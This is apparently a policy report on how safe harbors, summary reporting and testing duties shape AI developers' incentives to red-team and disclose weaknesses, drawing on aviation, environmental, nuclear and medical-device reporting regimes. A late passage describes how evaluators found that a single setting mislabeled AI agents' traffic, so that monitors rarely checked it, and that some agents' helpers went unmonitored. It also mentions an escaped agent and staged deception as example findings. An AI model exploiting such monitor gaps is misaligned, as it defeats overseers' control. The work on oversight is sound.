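In the earlier example, a developer pays for a search only if a report costs less than $875,000. Suppose a report costs $2m: $1m in fines, $500,000 in lawsuits, $400,000 in lost customers and $100,000 in staff time. Immunity from the fines lowers the cost to $1m, so the developer still doesn't search. If confidentiality prevents the loss of customers but not the lawsuits, it lowers the cost only to $1.6m. Together they lower it to $600,000, and the developer searches.

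Too much protection can also discourage searching. If lawmakers halved what a developer pays after an incident, from $50m to $25m, an unfound flaw would cost it only $2.5m on average, and a search wouldn't be worthwhile even if reports were free. A safe harbor encourages searching only if it protects developers that find their flaws and not those that don't.

A safe harbor can also increase reporting without increasing searching. In the example, a developer that can hide a finding at an average cost of $500,000 already searches, and it hides what it finds if a report costs more than that. If a safe harbor cuts the cost of a report to $300,000, the developer starts reporting, and the regulator learns much more from the same amount of red-teaming.

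### Immunity for near-collisions

American pilots and air traffic controllers used to leave many near-collisions unreported because they feared being punished for breaking rules, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969). From January 1968, the agency, which regulates flying and runs air traffic control, promised not to punish anyone involved in a near-collision that somebody reported, even if the report or a later investigation revealed a violation. People who filed reports could also ask the agency in writing to keep the details from the public.

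The FAA planned this as a one-year study, extended it, and ended the immunity on December 31, 1971. According to the agency's official chronology, reproduced in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson -- December 31* (2007), the FAA saw no need to continue because later reports had only confirmed the first year's findings. In the January 1972 edition of *Near Midair Collision Reporting*, the agency promised to keep encouraging reports without the immunity.

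Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, wrote that reports fell dramatically after immunity ended, until the FAA received too few to be useful and abandoned the program. This is the best-known evidence that immunity matters, but it rests on congressional testimony that gave no report counts. Eisenbraun also wrote that the immunity ended after about a year, but it lasted four years.

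Official counts of near-collisions can mislead. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, described how the FAA cited a fall in reports as a sign that flying was still safe after the government fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers in 1981. A consumer group obtained the raw reports and found that pilots had filed many that never reached the agency's database. The FAA then raised its figure for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589.

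### Reporting to NASA instead

In May 1975, the FAA began offering immunity to pilots and controllers who reported any unsafe condition, not just near-collisions. The immunity did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless flying, gross negligence or willful misconduct. Most aviation organizations opposed the program. They believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had supplied for the near-collision study, and the pilots' union wanted someone other than the FAA to handle the reports.

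The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which had no power to punish pilots. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in April 1976, NASA staff read each report, phoned the sender if they needed more detail, and aimed to remove the sender's name within 72 hours. They passed on names only in reports of crimes and accidents.

The number of reports rose about tenfold after NASA began receiving them instead of the FAA. The FAA had offered immunity both before and after the change, so immunity can't explain the increase. People seem to have cared a great deal about who would read their reports. But the FAA had also persuaded the main aviation organizations to recommend the new system to their members, and had agreed to keep airlines' names and aircraft models out of the database, so the switch to NASA may not explain the whole increase.

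NASA received more than 5,000 reports a year, though the system's designers had expected 2,000. One came from a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night. Controllers told him he could descend to 3,500 feet and steered him toward high ground. He had to ask at least three times before they told him that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. This was the second report of its kind, and the FAA changed its procedures at Las Vegas after NASA passed on the warning. An enforcement case against the pilot would probably not have revealed the problem with the procedures.

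### Does immunity shelter careless people?

In March 1979, FAA head Langhorne Bond announced that he would end the immunity. Under the original terms, one report protected everyone involved in an incident. Bond told Congress that this had blocked 116 enforcement cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. By those figures, the immunity blocked about one case in four. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they thought they might have come close to breaking a rule.

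Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the agency missed its 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether anyone had filed a report. Another 40% involved shortcomings in the FAA's equipment or procedures. NASA's managers examined about 3,300 of the FAA's inquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175, of which 21 involved matters the immunity didn't cover.

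The airline with the blank forms is less damaging to the system than Bond suggested. Its pilots filed reports to protect themselves, but to do so they had to describe what had gone wrong, which was often something nobody else would have reported. The more serious objection is that a pilot could break the same rule repeatedly and file a form each time.

The 1979 compromise dealt with this. The FAA could now investigate fully and record a violation even if someone had reported it. But it would not fine pilots or suspend their licenses if the violation was inadvertent, they could prove they had sent NASA a report within ten days, and they had no earlier violation on record since the program began in 1975. (The FAA later shortened this period to five years.) Each pilot's report protected only that pilot.

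People kept reporting under the stricter terms, which removed protection from deliberate and repeat offenders. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, the number of reports eventually rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000. Part of the growth probably came from heavier air traffic, and part from the new terms, which gave each crew member a reason to file a separate report on the same incident. The FAA still provides the money and the immunity, and NASA runs the program, according to NASA (2021).

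### Denmark and the Netherlands

In 1997, freedom-of-information law forced Denmark's aviation regulator to reveal the contents of its incident reports. Airlines complained, and in 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as it had in 1996, according to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). This suggests that publicity can deter people from reporting even without new penalties.

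Prosecution had the same effect in the Netherlands. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its takeoff in low visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol because its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court. The judges found them partly to blame but did not punish them, and controllers' reports then fell by 50%, as the journalist Julian Moxon recounted.

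Since Denmark changed its law in 2001, pilots and controllers must report incidents, and not reporting is an offense. The authorities cannot prosecute people on the basis of their own reports, and leaking a report is also an offense, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. The protection does not cover accidents, sabotage or reports filed after 72 hours. After two years, Danish officials told ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, that reporting had clearly improved. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who investigated incidents at Denmark's air traffic control company. Many of these reports must have concerned minor events, since reports of aircraft flying too close together rose much less, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

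This is the clearest evidence that a mandatory rule and a safe harbor can work together. But Parliament introduced the duty, the immunity and the confidentiality at once, so the increase doesn't show how much each contributed.

Unlike red-teamers, pilots and controllers also usually don't have to search for the problems they report. A controller who lets two aircraft get too close usually knows about it and only has to decide whether to report it. The Danish law got more of them to report without having to make anyone search.

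Searching can find problems that people don't report. In the United States, the FAA recorded 4,394 cases of aircraft flying too close to each other in 2012, twice as many as before (Bellamy, 2013). The agency attributed the increase to a new system that detected such cases automatically, because it had previously relied on controllers and pilots to report them. They may have told NASA in confidence about some of the missing cases, which the FAA's count would not include. They probably never noticed others, so immunity could not have brought those to light.

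### The EPA's Audit Policy

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tries to reward companies for looking for violations. Its Audit Policy, in force since 1996, can reduce the punitive part of the fine for a company that discovers its own violation, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. The reduction is 100% if the company found the violation through an audit or another systematic effort, and 75% if it did so some other way. The EPA can still charge the company for whatever it saved by breaking the law.

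The policy excludes violations that did serious harm, repeat violations at the same site within three years, and violations the company discovered only through monitoring it already had to do. A company also gets no discount if an inspector or someone suing it was about to reveal the problem.

Suppose a violation carries a punitive fine of $400,000 and has saved the company $100,000. If the company finds the violation in an audit and discloses it, it pays $100,000. If it finds the violation by accident and discloses it, it pays $200,000. If it stays silent and an inspector catches it, it pays $500,000. A company that cares only about fines will therefore disclose an audit finding only if its chance of being caught exceeds 20%, and an accidental finding only if that chance exceeds 40%. The discounts give such a company little reason to disclose if it is unlikely to be inspected.

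Research on who used the policy supports this. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that industrial sites were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them or if the law gave them immunity from prosecution for what they revealed. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) found that sites handling hazardous waste disclosed more if they faced frequent inspections.

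Stafford found that sites that disclosed violations were also less likely to be inspected afterward, a benefit the policy didn't promise, and that sites with poor records benefited most. A company could therefore disclose a minor violation, such as a late form, in the hope of avoiding an inspection that might uncover a serious one. Pfaff and Sanchirico, whose theory of self-audits had predicted something like this, later compared the violations that companies disclosed with those that the EPA found itself. They reported in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. That doesn't prove that companies were hiding worse ones, because an honest audit also finds mostly small problems, as nuclear plants learned in the 1990s.

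*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) is more encouraging. It also found that regulators shifted their attention away from sites that disclosed, but these sites went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests the regulators were mostly right to trust them. An earlier study by the same pair, of sites subject to the Clean Air Act, found that companies were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves if regulators watched them closely. Companies with poor records, which gained most from disclosing in Stafford's study, were less likely to keep such a promise.

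All this research uses counts of disclosures, inspections and violations, which don't establish whether the Audit Policy made companies audit more. A company that disclosed an audit finding may have planned the audit anyway. The policy binds only the EPA, so residents can still sue polluters under several environmental laws, and a disclosure may help them find violations. Some states have responded by giving companies a right to keep audit reports out of court. The EPA has opposed these laws because they also keep evidence from regulators.

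### Credit at nuclear weapons sites

Private contractors run most of America's nuclear weapons plants and national laboratories for the Department of Energy (DOE), which can fine them for breaking its safety rules. Under DOE's worker safety policy, the "single most important goal" of enforcement is for contractors to find and report their own problems early and correct them promptly.

The fine for a serious violation can reach $99,361 a day. DOE can reduce it by up to half if the contractor found the violation and reported it promptly, and by up to another half if the contractor corrected it quickly and thoroughly, so a contractor that earns both reductions in full pays nothing.

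Contractors can record minor violations in their own tracking systems instead of sending each one to DOE. DOE treats an entry as a report if it has access to the system and the entry identifies the problem as a violation. If DOE later decides that the contractor seriously mischaracterized a significant violation, the entry no longer counts as a report. Contractors still grade their own findings, but this rule helps discourage reclassification because a contractor that grades a finding too mildly can lose the discount.

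Several other terms encourage contractors to look for violations:

- If an accident reveals a violation that the contractor could have found earlier, DOE generally gives no discount for self-identification, even if the contractor then reports it.
- DOE can penalize a contractor for failing to report something it should have known about. The NRC normally doesn't do this, and neither do the American AI laws.
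- If a contractor finds more examples of the same violation while fixing the first, DOE may decide not to penalize them separately.

A rule that lets one report cover every later finding with the same cause matters because a company that has already reported one weakness is in a good position to find others like it. In the earlier model of weekly testing, a developer stopped early to avoid having to file another report. The rule would give that developer less reason to stop.

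Under its separate policy on classified information, the Department of Energy doesn't treat a violation as less serious merely because no manager was involved, since doing so could encourage managers to avoid getting involved. Without a similar rule, an AI company might keep its executives from seeing the red team's results.

DOE may waive a fine entirely for a violation that its own inspectors found, if the contractor did not commit it willfully and corrects it properly. That is fair to careful contractors but reduces the advantage of finding a problem first. It is hard to judge how much any of DOE's enforcement terms encourage contractors to look for problems, because DOE owns the sites, can read contractors' records and can cut their fees instead of fining them. Many contractors also have a government indemnity against claims from nuclear accidents, so they have less to fear from private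 lawsuits than an AI developer would.

### Safe harbors for AI developers

Immunity from fines would do little for American AI developers today, because the state laws don't fine them for having weak safeguards. The laws' confidentiality rules already reduce bad publicity, so a limit on using reports as evidence would be more valuable.

A regulator can't waive other people's right to sue, but a legislature can restrict the evidence they may use. Congress did this for cyberattack reports in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which was meant to make companies in sectors such as energy and finance report serious attacks. The act keeps the reports out of court and generally stops regulators from punishing a company based on information they obtained only from its report.

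The protection covers the report and documents written solely to prepare it, but not the underlying facts. If an AI law copied this rule, someone suing a developer could still demand the red team's original logs, and a cautious lawyer could still advise testers to write less down. Protecting the logs too would do more to remove the fear, but it would deprive victims of evidence they might need to show that the developer had been careless.

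A state safe harbor would also have to bind every official who might sue. California's suit against OpenAI relies on laws other than SB 53, so a promise not to seek penalties under SB 53 would not have prevented it.

Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed broader protection in June 2025. Her RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits over harm that occurs when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their models to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish the models' specifications and known failure modes, and update this information within 30 days of discovering a significant new failure mode. Developers that missed the deadline would lose the protection.

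This would make concealment riskier. But a developer that never looked for failures would have nothing to update and would keep its shield, which would lower the cost of any flaw it hadn't found. The proposal resembles the example in which halving the cost of an incident ended the search. California's SB 813, another bill from 2025, would have tied some protection in injury lawsuits to certification by an approved private body. That would give developers a better incentive to search if the certifier checked how thoroughly they had tested.

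Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable, because people won't volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. They propose a separate system for each purpose. The FAA, for example, runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers alongside its enforcement work.

Reports of AI weaknesses could go to a body with no power to punish, as pilots' reports go to NASA. But they would be harder to keep anonymous. Hundreds of thousands of people fly aircraft in the United States, while only a handful of companies train the most powerful AI models, and a description of a jailbreak would often reveal whose model it worked on. The body would have to rely on secrecy, with penalties for leaks, as in Denmark.

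Such a body could use the reports to update risk models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, discusses models that estimate the chance of serious harm and revise the estimate as evidence arrives, including from red-teaming. If a developer conceals a jailbreak, the estimate will be too low, and so will any estimate that assumes the same safeguard works elsewhere. Jackson, Raman and colleagues argue that progress will depend partly on independent evaluation and on "transparent and tiered disclosure." If the tiers gave regulators details that the public didn't see, companies would have less reason to fear bad publicity, though their lawyers would still worry about court cases.

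### Which conditions would suit AI?

The conditions that address the objections in other industries need some adjustment for AI, as the earlier example of a biology jailbreak in a released model shows.

If a rule requires developers to fix weaknesses promptly, it should require them to block the technique and its close variants, not to make the model immune to all jailbreaks, which is probably impossible.

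The ban on repeats also needs to be defined carefully. Competent testers nearly always find another jailbreak, so a developer that could claim protection only once in three years would lose it almost immediately. DOE and the NRC have a better definition, under which a problem is a repeat if a proper fix for the earlier one should have prevented it. A jailbreak that was patched in English but still worked in French would count as a repeat, but a new kind of attack would not.

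Excluding willful violations from the safe harbor is harder. Once the red team reports the jailbreak, the company knows that it is selling a model with a serious flaw. If continued sales could then count as willful, the company would lose the protection because its search succeeded. The rule could set a deadline for repairs and treat the violation as willful only if the company missed it.

Finally, a developer that finds the jailbreak and doesn't report it by the deadline should lose the protection, as a Danish controller does. This works only if developers can tell which weaknesses count. If the definition is vague, some will report everything to be safe, and others will stay silent because they fear their report will fall outside the safe harbor.

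None of these conditions protects a developer from delay. When the FAA offered immunity in 1975, it kept the power to take any corrective action that safety required, but this did pilots little harm. For an AI developer, corrective action may be the most expensive part of reporting, because a regulator that learned of the biology jailbreak might want the model withdrawn until the company fixed it. The regulator could promise never to ask for a withdrawal, but much of the reason for requiring the report is to let the regulator act on such a jailbreak.

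## Do summary reports work better than case-by-case reports?

A safe harbor makes each report less risky for the company that files it. Lawmakers could also replace most separate reports with summaries. Under a summary rule, every developer would report on fixed dates, perhaps every three months, and each report would cover all the weaknesses its testers had found since the last one.

Summary reporting changes the cost of each additional finding. In the worked example, the developer stopped searching once each report cost more than $875,000. Suppose instead that a quarterly summary costs $300,000 to prepare, plus $50,000 per finding. The developer owes the $300,000 whether or not it searches, so only the $50,000 per finding affects its decision. The search is then worth $264,000 more than it costs, nearly as much as if reports were free.

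Summary reports may also reduce bad publicity. A lone report of a biology jailbreak makes the news, but a summary with 30 entries is routine if every competitor files one the same week. Developers that haven't looked for weaknesses also have to file a summary, whereas under case-by-case reporting they would have nothing to report. If the form includes a question about testing, they have to disclose that they did none.

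Other risks would remain. Someone suing the developer could still demand the summary, and a regulator that read about a serious flaw could want the model withdrawn.

Arnold and Llerena would let companies anonymize their reports as well as aggregate them, so that governments could gather information "without punishing anyone for proactively uncovering issues." They also favor periodic deadlines, like those for SB 53's internal-use summaries, citing an argument from evaluation groups such as METR that fixed dates remove the incentive to rush an assessment just before a release. Only a small group of the most severe incidents would need a fast response. If a full report would distract engineers from containing the damage, the company could send a short notice first and the details later.

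If reports are anonymous, a regulator that learns a developer's classifier fails in one language can warn the whole industry, but it can't check whether that developer has fixed the fault.

### Device faults by the spreadsheet

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted reports in bulk from medical device makers for about two decades. Device makers must tell the agency when a product may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The FDA now receives more than 2 million device reports a year, most of them about malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive.

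Around 2000, about 15 FDA staff members were reviewing thousands of reports a month. Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, said reading so many similar ones was "mind-numbing," according to Kaiser Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. His solution became the Alternative Summary Reporting program. Manufacturers could apply for an exemption that let them send a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year instead of individual reports. Reviewers could scan the spreadsheet for new problems or spikes in known ones.

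The FDA intended the program for "specific well-known and well-characterized events," as quoted in Brennan (2019), *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*. Makers could report many serious injuries this way, but the only deaths they could report were from cardiac arrest possibly caused by certain heart valves that had been in place for at least five years.

The FDA granted 108 exemptions, and device makers filed more than six million reports under them, according to MedTech Dive. Kaiser Health News reporters removed duplicates and counted 5.7 million incidents, according to *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. Blood glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million and dental implants for 2.1 million.

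Doctors couldn't see any of this in MAUDE, the public database where they look up device failures, because the spreadsheets went into an internal database. The secrecy may have started because of the format. When someone suggested in 2018 that makers upload spreadsheets to MAUDE, the FDA replied that the software couldn't take them. But the FDA could have published the files elsewhere, as it eventually did. It had listed the exempt devices publicly at first, and Kessler didn't know why it had stopped. Robert Califf, a former FDA head, told Kaiser Health News that he had never heard of the program.

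### The stapler that looked safe

A surgical stapler cuts tissue and seals it in one motion. If it fails on a large blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death within minutes. After a stapler locked up during an operation he was assisting with, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE for similar cases and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

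Kaiser Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* reports that the FDA received nearly 110,000 reports about staplers and staples from 2011 to 2018 and kept about 56,000 of them from the public. In 2016, manufacturers filed 84 stapler reports publicly and nearly 10,000 through a program hidden from the public. Meanwhile, the agency left staplers in its lowest-risk class, alongside tongue depressors.

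The program also distorted comparisons between companies. Medtronic, the market leader, used the exemption for staplers, while its main rival, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, said it had not. A surgeon comparing the two in MAUDE would have missed thousands of Medtronic's malfunctions. A former device company manager told Kaiser Health News that sales staff could print out only the public reports. After the exemption ended, Medtronic's public reports about staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, an increase that reflects where the company filed reports more than any change in the staples.

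The FDA had the numbers, so secrecy doesn't fully explain why the warning was missed. A regulator that knows a problem is common can come to treat it as normal. In 2004, FDA staff member S. Lori Brown reported in a surgical journal that makers had filed more than 5,100 stapler reports in the program's first 28 months. The agency began reviewing stapler safety only in 2019, soon after the press coverage, and later moved staplers to a higher-risk class.

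Kaiser Health News also found that the spreadsheets included 59 deaths that makers should have reported individually, and only eight seemed to have been revised in later filings. The FDA said that such deaths made up 0.001% of the reports and that it had revoked some exemptions over ineligible events. Still, deaths are the easiest events to classify, so errors in grading injuries were probably more common.

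In June 2019, the FDA ended the program, revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions and released the old reports, according to ICIJ's *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports*.

Summary reporting clearly made filing easier, and makers sent in a great deal of information. It is unknown whether this led them to look harder for faults. Annual filings rose from 431,000 in 2014 to 481,000 in 2017, but that may be because more people were using the devices. Device makers also learn of many malfunctions from customers' complaints, so they have less control over what they find than a developer whose red team works in private.

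### What the FDA changed

FDA's *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* (2018) set out the replacement, which lets manufacturers of most device types summarize malfunctions every quarter. The summaries appear in MAUDE, and each must state how many events it covers. Manufacturers must file a separate summary for each combination of brand, model and type of problem. They had asked to cover whole product families in one summary, but the FDA refused because that would hide important details.

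Makers must still report some events one at a time:

- deaths and serious injuries;
- malfunctions that need urgent action to protect the public, and later ones of the same kind until the maker has dealt with the problem;
- malfunctions behind a recall that involves a risk to health, until the recall ends;
- the first malfunction of a type that the maker has never reported for that device; and
- anything else that the FDA asks for individually.

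Most devices can't enter the program until their category is two years old. If a maker learns that a malfunction it included in an earlier summary injured someone, it must file an individual report and reduce the summary's total by one.

The FDA proposed requiring individual reports for malfunctions linked to any recall, and some commenters warned that this might discourage companies from recalling devices voluntarily. The agency kept the requirement but exempted the least serious recalls, those unlikely to harm anyone. Neither the commenters nor the agency offered evidence of how many recalls the requirement might discourage.

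The FDA estimates that a summary takes about six minutes to submit, the same as a report on one event. Reporting 156 malfunctions in one summary instead of individually would therefore save more than 15 hours. The estimate leaves out the time spent investigating each malfunction, which the program doesn't reduce. Critics objected that a summary of 156 events still looks like one report in MAUDE unless the reader notices the number of events given in it.

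### Why a count misleads

Suppose that two AI developers each file a summary for the same quarter.

| | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of testing | 1,000 | 100 |
| Weaknesses found | 40 | 8 |
| Weaknesses found per 100 hours | 4 | 8 |

A customer who sees only the number of weaknesses will prefer Y, which reported a fifth as many. But Y's testers found twice as many weaknesses per hour. Y could have lowered its count by testing for only 50 hours, or reduced it to zero by not testing at all. If customers or regulators judge developers by the count, a summary rule discourages the search for weaknesses in much the same way as separate reports do.

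The FDA has the same difficulty with devices. According to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, the number of reports alone cannot show which of two devices fails more often. When journalists asked about the 2.4 million reports on glucose meters, an FDA spokesman replied that about 10% of Americans have diabetes and most of them use a meter several times a day.

Dividing by hours helps but can mislead, because testers tend to find the easy weaknesses first. If X's team found 15 of its 40 weaknesses in the first 100 hours, then X did worse than Y at the same point, although its average over the whole quarter was better. A company can also pad its hours. X could halve its rate by rerunning an old automated attack for another 1,000 hours and finding nothing new. A regulator therefore needs to know how long the testers worked, what they did, and when they found each weakness.

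### What an AI summary should contain

A useful summary would cover at least four things:

1. **Effort and methods.** The developer would list hours of expert work separately from automated testing, divide both by subject, such as biology or hacking, and describe what access the testers had.
2. **Findings by severity.** Developers would need a common rule for counting, since a jailbreak that works in ten languages could count as one weakness or ten. The summary would also give the point in the search at which testers found each one.
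3. **Time to repair.** The regulator would see how long each fix took and which weaknesses remained open. A developer with 40 findings and 38 quick repairs would have something to be proud of.
4. **Prompt separate reports for the gravest findings.** The summary would refer to these but not replace them.

Of the five example findings, the patched jailbreak and the staged deception would go in the summary. The biology jailbreak in a released model and the escaped agent would need separate reports. The monitor outage could go in the summary if a second monitor had covered the same traffic. The FDA's rule about new types of malfunction would also be worth copying, so that the first case of an unfamiliar kind of attack got its own report and later variants didn't.

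Requiring separate reports for grave findings brings back some of the cost that summaries remove. Suppose a separate report costs the developer $2m and a line in the summary costs $50,000. If one finding in ten is grave, the average cost per finding is $245,000, and the developer in the worked example still searches for weaknesses. If half are grave, the average is just over $1m, and the developer stops searching. The category of findings that require separate reports therefore has to be narrow.

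Even then, a developer could move its testers from biology, where most findings might be grave, to lower-risk subjects without changing its total hours. Breaking down the hours by subject would reveal the shift.

### Checking the grades

Summaries with severity levels give developers a reason to grade findings leniently, because a severe weakness requires an urgent report and may delay a release, while a moderate one only adds a line to a table. Managers could be similarly lenient when deciding whether a gap in their accounting checks was material. Vague categories also make a new problem easier to hide. The FDA expects device makers to use the most specific problem code that fits, such as "insulation issue" instead of "electrical issue," and an AI regulator could require the same precision about jailbreaks.

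The regulator could also check the grades by regrading a random sample of findings from the original test records. If a developer files 200 findings as moderate and ten of them should have been severe, a sample of 30 has about an 81% chance of including at least one of the ten. If only one was wrong, the chance would be 15%, so sampling is much better at detecting repeated misgrading than a single error.

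Competent people will sometimes grade the same jailbreak differently, but honest errors should fall in both directions. If the regulator's staff nearly always grade the sampled findings as more severe than the developer did, they have good reason to review the rest of the findings.

Sampling would also make relabeling riskier. In the earlier example, a developer that mislabeled a finding had a 1% chance of a $10m fine, so relabeling saved money on average if a report cost more than $100,000. If 30 of 200 findings are sampled, and a third of the mislabeled findings in the sample lead to a fine, the chance rises to 5% and the threshold to $500,000.

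The regulator would have to sample the raw test logs as well as the list of findings, since a weakness that nobody recorded as a finding would appear only in the logs. The law would also have to make developers keep those logs, because lawyers who advise against written breach reports would probably give similar advice about red-team records if the law allowed it. Device makers that file summaries must still keep a file on each event. With the logs, the regulator could confirm that Y ran 100 hours of tests, though a summary rule alone would not require Y to run more.

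## Can the law require the search itself?

Lawmakers could order Developer Y to test for more than 100 hours. A reporting duty discourages testing only if developers can choose how much to test, and a legal duty to test would take away some of that choice. The minimum standard for risk assessments that Arnold and Llerena suggest would work the same way.

In the worked example, a developer that would lose $2m by reporting a weakness loses $360,000 on average by searching for one, so it doesn't search. It would search if skipping the search cost more than that on average. A $1m fine would be enough if the regulator caught half the developers that skipped, and it would probably catch more, because a company can't easily produce logs of a test it never ran.

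A duty to test also makes it safer to punish concealment. In the earlier example, the developer stopped searching once the fine for hiding a finding passed $17.5m. If skipping the search also costs it $500,000 on average, it keeps searching however high the fine for concealment is.

### Testing badly on purpose

The developer could comply more cheaply by running a token test. Suppose one costs $100,000 and catches an existing flaw only 5% of the time. If a report costs $2m, the developer loses $60,000 on average with the token test and $360,000 with the real search. It therefore runs the token test, files the records and misses 95% of flaws. It would choose the real search only if it expected the token test to bring a penalty of more than $300,000, which requires a regulator that can tell the two apart.

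A statute could set several kinds of minimum, but a determined developer could meet each one without looking hard.

| What the law could specify | Example | How a developer could comply and still find little |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Refusal training, the misuse classifier and the monitor | Test each one alone and never check how they work together |
| Frequency | Before every release and every three months | Test just before a major change to the system |
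| Hours | 200 hours of expert work on each subject | Spend the hours repeating old attacks |
| Expertise | Testers with three years' relevant experience | Hire them, but don't tell them how the classifier works |
| Records | Complete logs of every attempt | Discuss promising ideas by phone and never try them |

Regulators can check testers' hours and qualifications, but the quality of a search depends on what testers do when something looks odd. If a model partly refuses a request in a strange way, a good tester may spend the afternoon investigating, while a tester whose manager wants a short list of findings moves on to the next item. Both record the same number of hours.

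Regulators can learn more by comparing a model's test results with and without its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should run both kinds of test by standardized methods and disclose the results to approved government bodies. The paper found that companies rarely ran both. The comparison would also help to expose token testing. Suppose testers get an unprotected model to answer 5% of dangerous biology questions, although the developer's own capability tests show that it can answer 60%. These testers aren't good at getting answers out of the model, so their failure to jailbreak the protected version proves little.

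A regulator could also have someone outside the red team plant faults, such as a classifier that ignores one language, and count how many the team finds. If competent testers find each planted fault 80% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time, then with ten faults and a pass mark of six, about 3% of competent teams would fail and about 5% of careless ones would pass. The testers shouldn't know when a system contains planted faults, because the developer could then assign its best people to that test.

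### What the law requires now

The EU comes closest to requiring a search. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing, using state-of-the-art methods. The Code of Practice describes suitable qualifications for evaluators and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators," as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. A signatory can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

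The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and can demand access to it. A developer that ran only a superficial test would risk the Commission finding weaknesses its own team had missed.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they complied with the part of the law that covers their published safety frameworks. If a framework promises 300 hours of red-teaming before each release, the auditor can check the time sheets. If it promises only suitable testing, almost any amount will pass. The audit therefore makes it harder for a company to break its promises, but gives it a reason to promise less. Even auditors with a firmer standard can miss a lot. Those working under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act endorsed most of the weak controls in Rice and Weber's study.

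California's SB 53 doesn't itself require an audit. A large developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators and, when it releases a model, state how much it involved them. It seems a developer could lawfully state that it didn't involve them at all.

### Evaluators inside the company

The most ambitious outside checks are voluntary. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access similar to an employee's to its systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues describe the first such assessment, in March 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the monitors that watch Anthropic's own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting mislabeled an agent's traffic, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. A separate bug left some agents' helpers unmonitored. METR thought the labeling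 flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's infrastructure.

Anthropic's own staff had not found these silent failures, and ordinary users could not have found them either. The case is good evidence that evaluators with inside access can make up for a weak internal search, though it was one person's work on part of one company's monitoring.

A short visit may not be enough. After the Hugging Face break-in, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research planned a two-day visit to OpenAI that ended up lasting six. They could not question the model involved, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

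On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators with ongoing access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive such access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the team has six members, with company laptops and office space.

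A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of two of the projects.

| Evaluator | Host | Size and length | Limits on what it can publish |
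|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Anthropic can't block a report, but can ask METR to remove narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI can ask for the removal of nonpublic information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

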